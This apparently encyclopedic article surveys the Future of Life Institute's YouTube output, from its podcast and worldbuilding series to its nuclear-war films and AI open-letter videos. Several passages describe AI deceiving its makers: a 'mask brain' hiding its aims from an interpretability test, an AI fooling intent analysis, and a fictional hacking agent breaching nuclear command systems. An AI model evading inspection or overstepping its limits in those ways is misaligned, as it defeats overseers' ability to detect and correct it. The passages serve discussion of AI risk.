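# The Future of Life Institute's YouTube channel, 2022 to 2025: podcast, films and campaign videos

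## The channel, its interview podcast and the Imagine A World series

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants to reduce large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, is its president, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre is its executive director. According to FLI's *2022 Annual Report*, it was founded in 2014 and ran largely on volunteers until 2021, when the programmer Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it a large unconditional donation that serves in part as an endowment. FLI has relied on that money since. In 2022 it took in about $10,000 and spent $4.4 million, 15% of it on media and outreach, so it does not need its videos to earn money.

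FLI's YouTube channel carries a long-form interview podcast, short films, and videos that support its open letters. Before 2022 its reputation rested on two films about autonomous weapons, which find, select and kill people without a human decision. In *Slaughterbots* (2017), a company executive shows a cheering audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and kills with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then turn swarms of these drones on politicians and students. The sequel, *if human: kill()*, came out on 30 November 2021, shortly before a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. In this film, according to FLI's press release *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the weapons have spread from armies to any group that wants to kill on a large scale. The film also proposes a new treaty banning autonomous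 weapons that target people, a remedy FLI took from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

FLI acknowledged in the same release that some critics had called the first film unrealistic and technically unfeasible. It replied that such weapons had since appeared on the battlefield, but did not say where. The argument is weaker than it looks, because one use of an autonomous weapon in a war is very different from the cheap, face-recognising swarms in the film.

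### The podcast from Lucas Perry to Gus Docker

The FLI Podcast began in 2015, and by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute's feed held 269 episodes, about 310 hours of audio. Lucas Perry hosted the podcast until early 2022 and covered a wide range of subjects. Episodes released between January and March 2021 include one on abolishing nuclear weapons, one on drone swarms, and one on whether the universe is a kind of computation. Perry also put out a special release on meditation and the loss of the ego, with a note that it was not an FLI Podcast. Several of these conversations lasted more than an hour and a half.

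Perry mentioned his departure in an episode with the philosopher David Chalmers, and again on 9 February 2022 at the start of *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). He was leaving to start his own show on wisdom, philosophy and science, and FLI was looking for someone to choose the guests, conduct the interviews, and produce and publish the episodes.

Gus Docker introduces himself as the podcast's new host at the start of *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022), which FLI published on 6 October 2022, a date the podcast feed confirms. FLI's annual reports are a poor guide to when he started, since those for 2022 and 2023 each put the relaunch in "this year". Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen and, according to FLI's staff biography, is active in Effective Altruism Denmark, part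 of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

That first episode lasts 47 minutes and is typical of the show. In it, Philip Reiner, a former Pentagon and White House official who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which a state detects attacks and orders the use of nuclear weapons. FLI returned to the subject the following summer in its film *Artificial Escalation*.

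Reiner starts by describing the complexity of these systems. The American version consists of more than 200 separate systems that have accumulated since the early 1950s, and he says that even the head of US Strategic Command has admitted to not really understanding how it all works. Docker has heard that much of the technology is old and asks whether there is a reason. Security is part of the reason, because digital parts are vulnerable to intrusion. People in the field assume that someone has already broken in, and one commander has suggested going back to analogue equipment in places. But the need for speed favours newer technology. Reiner recalls a national security adviser who had three minutes to make sense of a warning before the president got four minutes to decide, and he thinks the interval has only shrunk since. A state that fears being hit first wants faster systems, but its rival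 responds and both end up less safe. His example is Russia's planned autonomous nuclear torpedo, which he expects would provoke American countermeasures that leave Russia worse off.

Docker describes this as a cycle of escalation that every country has reason to join, though none wants it. Reiner agrees, calls it the security dilemma, and then makes the more surprising argument that better NC3 can reduce the danger. He says a government that trusts its systems to keep working after a strike has less reason to fire first and needs fewer warheads, and he credits this confidence with some of the large cuts at the end of the Cold War. Docker rightly asks whether a state can make its systems safer without also making them more capable. Reiner says it can, citing past talks between Washington and Moscow, but he names no specific measure. Docker could have pressed him further. Reiner gives no evidence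 that this confidence contributed to the Cold War cuts, and a government that trusts its command system might just as well feel freer to make threats.

The conversation then turns to hotlines. Docker suggests that communication between nuclear states is almost purely good. Reiner mostly agrees, but he notes that leaders have tried to use the US-Soviet line to manipulate each other, and that a line to China is no use if nobody in Beijing picks up. The existing lines also connect only two governments at a time, whereas a nuclear crisis over Ukraine would also involve France, Britain and probably China. Reiner's institute proposes a system named CATALINK, which would use a simple text-messaging device built from the chip up so that others could verify its security. Listeners should bear in mind that his enthusiasm is for his own organisation's project. The last quarter of an hour covers AI in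 nuclear command and the war in Ukraine.

### How the show changed

Docker's second interview broadly about AI came four weeks later and shows the other half of his early agenda. In *Ajeya Cotra on how Artificial Intelligence Could Cause Catastrophe*, Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, works through a scenario about a model that a company might train in the near future with only naive safety features. She asks whether it could learn long-term planning, understand human psychology and deceive its makers, and what would follow once the company deployed it. The feed lists the episode as 54 minutes long and dates it to 3 November 2022. *Vincent Boulanin on Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* followed on 8 December 2022 and joined the two subjects by asking how AI might enter nuclear weapons systems and whether a human should stay in the loop.

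FLI's podcast still covered nuclear war in spring 2024, when the writer Annie Jacobsen gave a second-by-second timeline of how such a war could unfold. In November and December 2025, every episode was about AI, and several concerned the conduct of AI companies more than the behaviour of AI models. On 7 November, Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, discussed protections for employees who report safety problems. On 27 November, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, discussed OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics. On 23 December, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that people could lose economic and political power gradually, without any sudden takeover by machines.

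All 20 episodes that FLI released between 7 November 2025 and 12 June 2026 deal with AI, although FLI's *About* page for the show still lists biotechnology and nuclear weapons among its guests' topics.

The titles and format changed along with the subjects. In 2022, titles gave the guest's name and then the topic. By late 2025, they stated a claim and put the guest in brackets, as in "Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)". The early Reiner episode begins with a spoken welcome, while the later ones begin with a preview of about a minute, and the show notes credit an outside producer. Episodes had timestamped chapters throughout the period, as they did under Perry. They also got longer again. All five from the last two months of 2025 run over an hour, and the one with the philosopher William MacAskill runs over two. The median across the show's history is an hour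 and five minutes.

New episodes appeared about every eleven days in the first half of 2026, although FLI's front page for the podcast describes it as weekly. Docker does not host every episode. On 6 February 2026, FLI published on the feed an interview that Nathan Labenz had conducted for his own show, *The Cognitive Revolution*, and in March it published a reading, two hours and 43 minutes long, of an essay on AI and cancer.

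### A contest for futures worth wanting

*Imagine A World*, an eight-part series from September and October 2023, had a different host and a very different mood. It came out six months after FLI published its pause letter, but it grew out of a contest from early 2022, which Perry had announced in his February episode.

In that episode, Aguirre argued for the contest on the grounds that writers have put enormous effort into imagining how the world goes wrong and very little into imagining how it goes right. He compared this to raising children. Parents have to picture accidents to prevent them, but a parent who pictured nothing else would not be a great one. Anna Yelizarova, who ran the project with him, added that hopeful futures are harder to invent because a detailed one needs answers to problems nobody has solved. They borrowed the craft of worldbuilding from novelists and film studios,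 who work out the politics, technology and history of a fictional place before setting a story there.

The rules on FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* page required entries to be set in 2045, in a world where artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FLI defined as AI at least as good as a human at every task, has existed for at least five years. In this world, the United States, the European Union and China hold an uneasy balance of power, there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the world is not a dystopia. Entrants had to explain how this came about. They submitted a timeline from 2022 onwards with two events and one data point for every year, two stories of 750 to 1,000 words about a day in someone's life, short written answers to a set of questions, and a piece of art, music or video. FLI asked for plausible worlds, not probable ones, and said that worldbuilding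 is not prediction.

Aguirre admitted to a tension in these rules, since AGI ought to change nearly everything, yet the rules keep the world's politics close to those of 2022. He left entrants to resolve it, including by explaining how humanity had kept control of the technology. This makes the contest more interesting than its optimistic premise suggests, because nobody could satisfy the rules without some account of AI safety.

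The total prize money was up to $100,000, with $20,000 for first place. FLI offered larger prizes to larger teams, so a team of five would share twice what a lone entrant would get. It received 144 submissions from 44 countries, created by 352 people, and gave prizes to 18 teams.

FLI's *Imagine A World* (2023) devoted an episode of 51 to 64 minutes to each of eight contest winners. The first two episodes came out on 5 September 2023 and the rest followed weekly until 17 October. Guillaume Riesen, who has a background in neuroscience, presented all of them. Each episode opens with a clip from the interview and a short announcement about the contest. Riesen then describes the world and interviews the people who invented it, with occasional scripted narration. They discuss how the team worked, which novels and films influenced its world, what daily life there would be like, and how that world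 survived the arrival of AGI. One team imagined AI that lets people talk with animals, and another, from Kenya, imagined nations with no territory.

### "To Light": frightening governments into cooperation

Mako Yass, a programmer and self-described "stray philosopher-designer" from Auckland, won first prize working alone. In his world, an AI-designed living drug called Brightmoss cures most diseases and greatly extends life, and dove-shaped drones distribute it for free. People can move their minds into sturdier forms, and every human owns an equal share of humanity's future resources. In the *Imagine* episode on "To Light", Riesen doubts that people would accept this as readily as Yass hopes, given religious objections and poor mental health. Yass agrees that a good future must leave room for people who refuse.

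Yass posted an appendix to the entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter, Theodore, called it absurd to worry about living forever when humanity cannot support the lifespans it already has. Yass answered that it would have been dishonest to depict a history in which today's social and economic reforms turned out to matter most. Yass himself raised the more serious doubts, which are about AI.

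Yass's safety proposal, "demoncatting", is short for demonstration of cataclysmic trajectory. Researchers would first work out how an AI system stores what it knows, by searching for patterns that any well-informed mind must contain. If something in the system relates to other things in the way that the sky relates to blue, the sea and the land, it probably stands for the sky, and each match makes the next one easier to find. Next they would find how the system asks itself questions and insert their own, so that it answers as honestly as it would in private thought. They would then ask about the future, for example whether anything like a human would still be walking around in a century if the system had free access to the internet. If the system answered no, researchers would take the answer to world leaders as evidence of the danger. In Yass's story, the shock leads to a global alliance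 that builds safe AI.

FLI's page for the episode describes tests that could reveal an AI's "true intentions", but Yass says in his appendix that the method is not a reliable test of whether an AI shares human goals. An AI that expects inspection might build what he calls a mask brain, a large and legible mind that sincerely believes in its own good will, while a small hidden remnant keeps the original aims and waits. Keeping the AI ignorant of humans would not help, he argues, because a system that reasons well will infer that somebody built it. He does not know how to prevent this, but still thinks the method is worth having because it only needs to catch a dangerous system some of the time to frighten governments into acting. That is a reasonable defence of the method as an alarm, but it does not address cases where the method fails to detect a dangerous system. The first step also assumes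 that researchers can decode an AI's knowledge, which Yass concedes may not be a safe assumption.

### "Core Central": one AI for the whole world

Seven Cambridge researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) shared second prize for a world that instead becomes more centralised. CSER announced the award in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In this world a single AGI, the core system, branches into thousands of semi-independent parts that serve countries, communities and individuals. The team modelled it on the octopus, which has much of its brain in its arms. By 2043 every government uses the system in its administration, because countries that adopt it prosper and their neighbours follow. The story ends with the world about to vote on forming one state.

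Two team members, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, explain the safety side in the *Imagine* episode on "Core Central". They want only one AGI of this kind because two with slightly different values might fight over how best to help humanity, with humanity caught in between. A series of early scares has pushed researchers to develop "intent analysis", which identifies what a system is trying to do and how it plans to do it. The plan matters more because an AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as protecting musicians' copyright, could plan to achieve it by deleting songs from people's memories. After that, the Preservation and Alignment Organization, made up of about 10,000 people and parts of the AI itself, watches for any branch that drifts from its purpose, and the system cuts out a bad branch as a body might remove a cancer.

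Riesen asks what would happen to a branch that merely started wanting to write beautiful music. The answer is that it could perhaps have a new job, but if a branch can drift from education to gardening, nobody can be sure it won't then drift to murder.

The guests acknowledge that an AI might deceive itself about its intentions and so pass the analysis, that the monitoring body can only keep a system on course if it is already well-behaved, and that a world government might turn totalitarian. When Riesen calls the place a "mostly positive surveillance state", they reply that people could opt out and that the data would be anonymous. They then admit that those who opt in might get better services, which makes the choice much less free. One guest is also unsure how he feels about the power gap that draws in reluctant countries.

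Jackson Wagner, a rival finalist, compared the entries in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. He thought a seven-person team's world could have come from a UN report, and he recommended Yass's to readers who wanted wild science fiction. The two entries are more alike on AI safety, since both depend on reading an AI's mind and both raise the concern that the AI could fool whoever is reading it. Wagner's own entry, the subject of the first episode, focuses instead on governments, which first learn to make better decisions with tools such as prediction markets and are then wise enough to coordinate on AI.

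FLI did not endorse the entrants' ideas, and each episode carries a notice that its ideas are not FLI positions. In the series trailer, FLI asks listeners whether they would want to live in each world and, if not, what they would prefer. FLI did set the premise, that AGI arrives by 2040 and the years after it go well, but as an exercise rather than a forecast.

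## The two nuclear war films of summer 2023

In the summer before *Imagine A World* began, FLI released two films about nuclear war. *How would a nuclear war between Russia and the US affect you personally?* (2023), released on 29 June, simulates an all-out war between the two countries. *Artificial Escalation* (2023), released on 17 July, is a short drama about how a war between the United States and China might start after both have put AI into their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems.

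FLI's model for this kind of work was a pair of films from 1983, whose makers received its annual award in 2023. In *WarGames*, a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, and *The Day After* shows what a nuclear war does to ordinary people. FLI says in its *2023 Annual Report* that both films influenced policymakers. Its own two films divide the subject in much the same way.

### The simulation and nuclear winter

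Max Tegmark worked on the simulation with a group of scientists, using only unclassified data, and explained it the same day in a TIME essay, *Here's How Bad a Nuclear War Would Actually Be* (2023). Who starts the war makes little difference, because the other side detects the launch and fires back before the missiles land. Missiles from American submarines west of Norway reach Russia after about ten minutes, and Russian ones from north of Canada hit the United States a few minutes later. The first explosions destroy electronics and power grids with an electromagnetic pulse. The next ones hit command centres and launch sites. Both sides also target major cities, partly to slow the enemy's recovery, and Russia strikes Britain and France.

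Most of the deaths come later, from hunger. Firestorms in the cities send black smoke above the rain clouds that would otherwise wash it out. Winds spread the smoke across much of the northern hemisphere within days, and sunlight heats it and keeps it aloft for up to a decade. According to Tegmark, farmland in Kansas would cool by about 20°C. His death toll comes from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Xia, Robock and colleagues, which estimates that over 5 billion people could starve, including around 99% of those in the United States, Europe, Russia and China.

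FLI has been careless with these numbers. Six days after the release, its newsletter *Our Most Realistic Nuclear War Simulation Yet* (2023) said that 99% of all humans would starve, but Tegmark gave that figure only for those four places. FLI's web page for *Artificial Escalation* says nuclear winter could kill two in three people, which fits the paper. But in the backstory FLI published for the same film, nearly 8 billion people starve while the world still produces 27% of its pre-war food.

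On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader also objected to the video under a post that shared it and used its title. The reader was disappointed that FLI mentioned nuclear winter without adding that it is quite unlikely with today's arsenals, linked to an analysis by Luisa Rodriguez, and advised against sharing the video as it stood. Someone replied that Rodriguez still predicts a "nuclear autumn" that could kill roughly 30 to 90% of humanity. The reader agreed that this would be horrible, but accused FLI of picking extraordinarily high numbers, and worried that a well-informed friend would notice and then discount other warnings about existential risk.

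The defender conceded the point and blamed a lack of research, citing Google Scholar's 14,900 results for "nuclear winter" against 2.6 million for "global warming" and 3 million for "climate change", a gap of 375 times. That figure double-counts the many papers that use both climate terms, so 200 is probably nearer.

The critic has a good case about the missing caveat but a weaker one about the number. Five billion people is a little over 60% of humanity, well inside the range the reply attributes to Rodriguez, while the newsletter's 99% is outside it. The estimate depends on several uncertain steps, including how much of each city burns, how much smoke rises high enough to stay in the atmosphere, and whether countries keep trading food. Tegmark writes in the essay that "huge uncertainties remain" and that the toll could be lower or higher, but the critic says the video omits this warning.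 FLI was at least paying for research to reduce the uncertainty, with over $4 million for ten projects on subjects such as urban fires and crop production.

The simulation kept circulating without FLI's help. In June 2025, during a shaky ceasefire between Israel and Iran, LADbible's *Realistic simulation shows what would happen* recommended it to readers as particularly realistic.

### *Artificial Escalation*, minute by minute

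FLI made *Artificial Escalation* with the production company Space Film & VFX. FLI's newsletter *Hollywood Talks AI* lists five causes of the film's catastrophe: accidental escalation at machine speed, AI built too deeply into high-stakes functions, humans giving away too much control, humans unable to tell what is real, and an arms race that everyone loses. The plot is easiest to follow in *Artificial Escalation: The Backstory*, a timeline that FLI based the film on and that gives references for most of its events.

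The arms race begins in 2027, when Stratoenergetics, the fictional company behind the drones in *Slaughterbots*, sells the US military a decision-support system called TLDR. The company's engineers train it in simulations until its advice closely matches that of human experts and arrives much faster. China builds a very similar system. By 2031 the United States has given Taiwan cruise missiles that could carry nuclear warheads and refuses inspections to verify that they don't. China has dropped its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and keeps its missiles ready to fire at short notice.

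At 2:18 a.m. US Mountain Time on 26 October 2032, a Chinese drone malfunctions during an exercise and strays into Taiwanese airspace. TLDR identifies it correctly and gives Taiwan's commanders a set of options, and they choose to shoot it down. Chinese officers think this is an overreaction. They have also been looking for an excuse to test an AI hacking agent and have told their own system to prioritize such a test, so it proposes one. The agent gets into Taiwan's network, finds a connection to American NC3 that Washington has publicly denied, and breaks in by sending a fax to a machine in Nebraska. Its designers had discouraged it from entering nuclear systems but had not made this impossible. In this film, the trouble arises because both sides have built AI too deeply into high-stakes functions.

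American systems then detect the intrusion and go on alert. Chinese monitoring software detects this and raises its own alert, and TLDR responds by readying American and Taiwanese missile defences, a step that needs no human approval. Chinese software classifies this as a sign of a first strike, because experts had taught it that an American attack would begin that way, and orders missiles to move. The central exchange takes 24 seconds.

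China's protective measures include flooding American systems with false data, a step nobody in Beijing chose. TLDR now receives contradictory reports from ships, satellites and radar, far outside its training, and neither it nor its operators can tell which are real. It recommends DEFCON 2, one step below the highest American alert level. Officers accept the advice with little pushback, as if it were an order, which is the clearest case of people giving up control.

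Chinese officers make the same mistake when their system suggests moving small underwater drones closer to American submarines. One drone gets too close to the USS *Nebraska*, which launches a decoy torpedo. The drone has instructions to avoid capture, so it blows itself up and sinks the submarine with everyone on board. Beijing does not know this has happened.

People make the remaining decisions, with very bad information. The US president approves a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese nuclear warheads, and his advisers regard this as a measured response. Taiwan fires 34 conventional cruise missiles, and China cannot tell that they are conventional. At 3:51, about an hour and a half after the first drone went off course, China launches 376 warheads. The United States fires back four minutes later.

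### The case FLI made with it

Anthony Aguirre, Tegmark and Emilia Javorsky, the director of FLI's Futures programme, set out the argument in *'Artificial Escalation'*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They published it the day before the United Nations Security Council held its first meeting on AI.

They call AI in NC3 "a terrible idea" and give five reasons. Two opposing systems can push each other to extremes even if each passed its tests, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Nobody has data from a nuclear war between modern powers, so developers have to train on simulations built from guesses about the enemy. Networked systems can be hacked, and one failure can spread through all of them. AI-generated misinformation makes it harder to know what is happening. Officers under stress will tend to defer to a machine whose reasoning they cannot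 follow.

The last reason concerns how people might lose control of AI. The three authors think the most realistic way is that people hand over control willingly while believing they still have it, rather than losing it to a rogue system or a malicious user, as in most stories. So having a human in the loop is not enough. Tegmark repeated this in an email interview with TIME when asked whether military guardrails could solve the problem. He added that guardrails do nothing about hacking or false information, and that the US government opposed a treaty that would force its adversaries to adopt them.

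The *Bulletin* article calls on governments to set hard limits, build trust and transparency, and keep meaningful human control over high-stakes decisions. FLI's web page for the film also calls for prohibiting some uses of AI in NC3. Neither specifies which uses. A program that sorts satellite photographs is very different from one that drafts launch options, so a rule against AI in "critical functions" has to define which functions are critical. Tegmark told TIME that experts at a body like the US Food and Drug Administration should have to approve dangerous AI products before they are released. That might work for commercial systems, but such a regulator seems unlikely to get much authority over classified military software.

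The article also says little about why armed forces want this technology. In the film, both governments adopt AI to give commanders better intelligence and more time. If it did that reliably, it could make war less likely. Philip Reiner made a similar argument on the podcast, that trustworthy command systems reduce the pressure to fire first. Most of the article's objections are good reasons to doubt that AI would be reliable, but it never weighs them against the possible benefit.

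### Which parts of the story hold up

The general dangers have decent support. The Bulletin article cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which lists faster warfare, accidental escalation, misread intentions and weaker human control among the risks of AI in NC3. It also cites a US commission on AI and national security, which warned that AI would probably leave less time to de-escalate. The network that TLDR connects to resembles a real Pentagon programme, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to link sensors from every military service and use AI to recommend weapons.

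False alarms have also happened in reality. FLI's newsletter recounts that on 3 June 1980, American warning screens showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines before anyone realised it was a glitch. A faulty chip had caused it. The incident supports FLI's point that people need time to doubt a machine, but it also shows that a machine can cause such a scare without AI.

The dramatic licence is in the chain of events. FLI's references support each element separately, but it takes a lot of bad luck to get from a stray drone to a nuclear war. The fax, the exploding underwater drone and the failure of every attempt to make contact all have to happen on the same night. Even according to the backstory, TLDR should probably have been programmed to report that it was far outside its training. Several of the most dangerous elements also have nothing to do with AI. Missiles that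 might or might not be nuclear, a policy of launching on warning and the lack of a working hotline would make any crisis over Taiwan dangerous. One commenter discussing *Artificial Escalation* on the Scanalyst forum called something like it "entirely plausible", which seems fair for this type of accident but too generous for this particular sequence.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London later tested how language models behave in nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action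 with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) wrongly reported this as the share of games in which nuclear weapons were used, while King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* correctly describes threats. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choice.

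Two of Payne's results fit the film well. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, and the other side could not tell them from deliberate attacks. The models also never chose any of the eight concession options. But 21 games is a small sample, and Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. His models also played heads of state, while TLDR only gives advice.

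*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that advisory role. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and had eight models recommend a course of action from a fixed list. They varied the countries and wording and ran each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, nearly always as a threat. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. For three models, the rate rose when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option.

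These rates are much lower than Payne's, but a single multiple-choice question is very different from a long contest against an opponent. The inconsistency is more worrying, because all five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. An officer who treated one answer as an order, as the film's officers do, would be acting partly on chance. Neither experiment included officers, so neither tested FLI's central claim about human deference.

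### What governments have agreed since

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle together in November 2024. American and Chinese security experts have proposed building on it with safeguards for military AI more broadly (*US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, The News International, 2026).

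Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader agreement in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons specifically. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

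These promises would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they would not have prevented the war in *Artificial Escalation*, where humans approve the alert level, the movement of the underwater drones and the cyberattack on China's warheads. A promise to involve a human does not guarantee that the person will have enough time or that the information on the screen will be true.

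An earlier and less dramatic agreement may help more. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the film's backstory, officers in both countries try to call each other and fail because nobody arranged a reliable line before the crisis. Older arms control treaties are in poor shape, and New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements about AI in nuclear systems may now be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements.

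## Videos for the pause letter and the superintelligence statement

FLI published its pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, three months before the first of the nuclear films. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It pointed out that societies had paused dangerous technologies before, and hoped for "a long AI summer" in which people could enjoy the systems they already had. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed early, and by September more than 30,000 people had signed.

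Some of the early signatures on the pause letter were false. FLI explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had shared the letter on social media before its release, and that people had maliciously added other people's names. FLI then improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

The pause never happened. FLI's statement for the six-month anniversary, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), lists what governments did instead: the EU strengthened its draft AI law, Congress held hearings, the White House called emergency meetings, and Britain prepared an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. FLI says its letter started this global conversation. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* says only that the letter helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. This more modest claim seems safer,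 because ChatGPT was released only four months before the letter and would have worried politicians anyway.

### Little video in the spring

Video seems to have played a small part in the letter's launch. FLI followed the letter with written answers to critics on 31 March and a set of policy recommendations in April. FLI's video archive has no entry between August 2022 and 17 July 2023, when *Artificial Escalation* came out. The archive is incomplete, though, since it leaves out the nuclear war simulation of 29 June.

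The podcast covered the letter in a special episode, *Jaan Tallinn on Pausing Giant AI Experiments*. Tallinn co-founded Skype and FLI. He recorded the interview soon after the letter came out, although FLI may have published it later. A guest host named Nathan interviewed him, rather than Gus Docker. They discuss Tallinn's investments in AI companies, the race between laboratories, his estimate of the chance of a life-ending catastrophe, and what a GPT-5 project might look like. The chapter on what a six-month pause would achieve starts after 80 minutes and lasts six minutes.

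Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the letter, gave a much shorter defence in a video for the World Economic Forum. Some people thought the letter would ban AI research. Russell replied that it called for a pause on developing and releasing still more powerful models, so that slow-moving governments could catch up on regulation.

### Two videos for one anniversary

FLI made a video for the letter's six-month anniversary, but its records don't make clear which of two videos it was. The archive lists "The AI Pause. What's Next?" on 22 September 2023, the day of the anniversary, and "Regulate AI Now" on 28 September. FLI's 2023 annual report mentions one video commemorating the six months, without giving its title, which sounds like the first. But FLI's newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* includes an untitled video calling on US lawmakers to regulate AI "before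 it's too late", which sounds like the second. The newsletter went out between 26 September and 3 October, because five episodes of *Imagine A World* were available at the time, so "Regulate AI Now" could have just come out.

FLI most likely made two videos and promoted "Regulate AI Now" in the newsletter, but it may have listed a single video twice under different titles. FLI does not name anyone who appears in the video, in either the newsletter or the annual report.

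FLI used the video to appeal to Congress, after appealing to the laboratories in March. Its anniversary statement called for developers to register large concentrations of computing power, for audits of powerful systems, and for licences that a company would get only after proving its system safe, secure and ethical. FLI also asked the press and the public to put a list of safety questions to AI companies. Anthony Aguirre complained that governments had no way to steer or halt AI development: "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now." Aguirre (2023) made a similar case in The Hill, a newspaper read in Congress, warning that the window for taking control was closing rapidly.

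A month later FLI and the youth movement Encode Justice sent leading members of Congress *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), which backed a federal licensing system with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. So the anniversary video was part of a lobbying effort more than a signature drive, and by then another signature on the pause letter could achieve little.

It was also a small part of that effort. In its annual report, FLI lists six examples of its communications after the letter, and the other five are articles or interviews with news outlets.

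### Hoffman's complaint and Tegmark's answer

Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling", as though only they cared about humanity. He thought they had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. Others accused the signatories of exaggerating what existing language models could do.

The accusation of hype is the weaker criticism. FLI wanted to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that could be sensible even if GPT-4 itself was fairly harmless. Hoffman's criticism is stronger, because a voluntary pause depended on the goodwill of the people the letter annoyed.

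Max Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal was to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down. He said many had kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites. His account may well be true, but it is also convenient, given that no pause happened. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter, was less pleased with the resulting discussion. He said in FLI's anniversary statement that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

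Tegmark wanted rules requiring makers of advanced chips to know who their big customers were, and legal liability for companies whose systems cause massive harm. Albergotti asked whether a lawsuit would come too late. Tegmark agreed that it would for human extinction, but thought liability for smaller disasters would teach companies to be careful before then.

### The statement of October 2025

FLI's superintelligence statement of 22 October 2025 is a single sentence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and there must be strong public "buy-in". Unlike the pause letter, the statement has no time limit and does not use an existing model as the threshold for what is prohibited.

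FLI has given two different definitions of the superintelligence it wants to prohibit, and a regulator would need to know which one applies. *Statement on Superintelligence*, the campaign's own site, defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Hardin's launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, requires only that the AI outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

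The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry, and several evangelical leaders. In *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had run its own letter about extinction in 2023, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

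The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 leading figures among the signatories on the first day, when FLI announced a total of over 15,000 signatures. By the end of the month there were almost 65,000, which FLI rounded up in the headline of its October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

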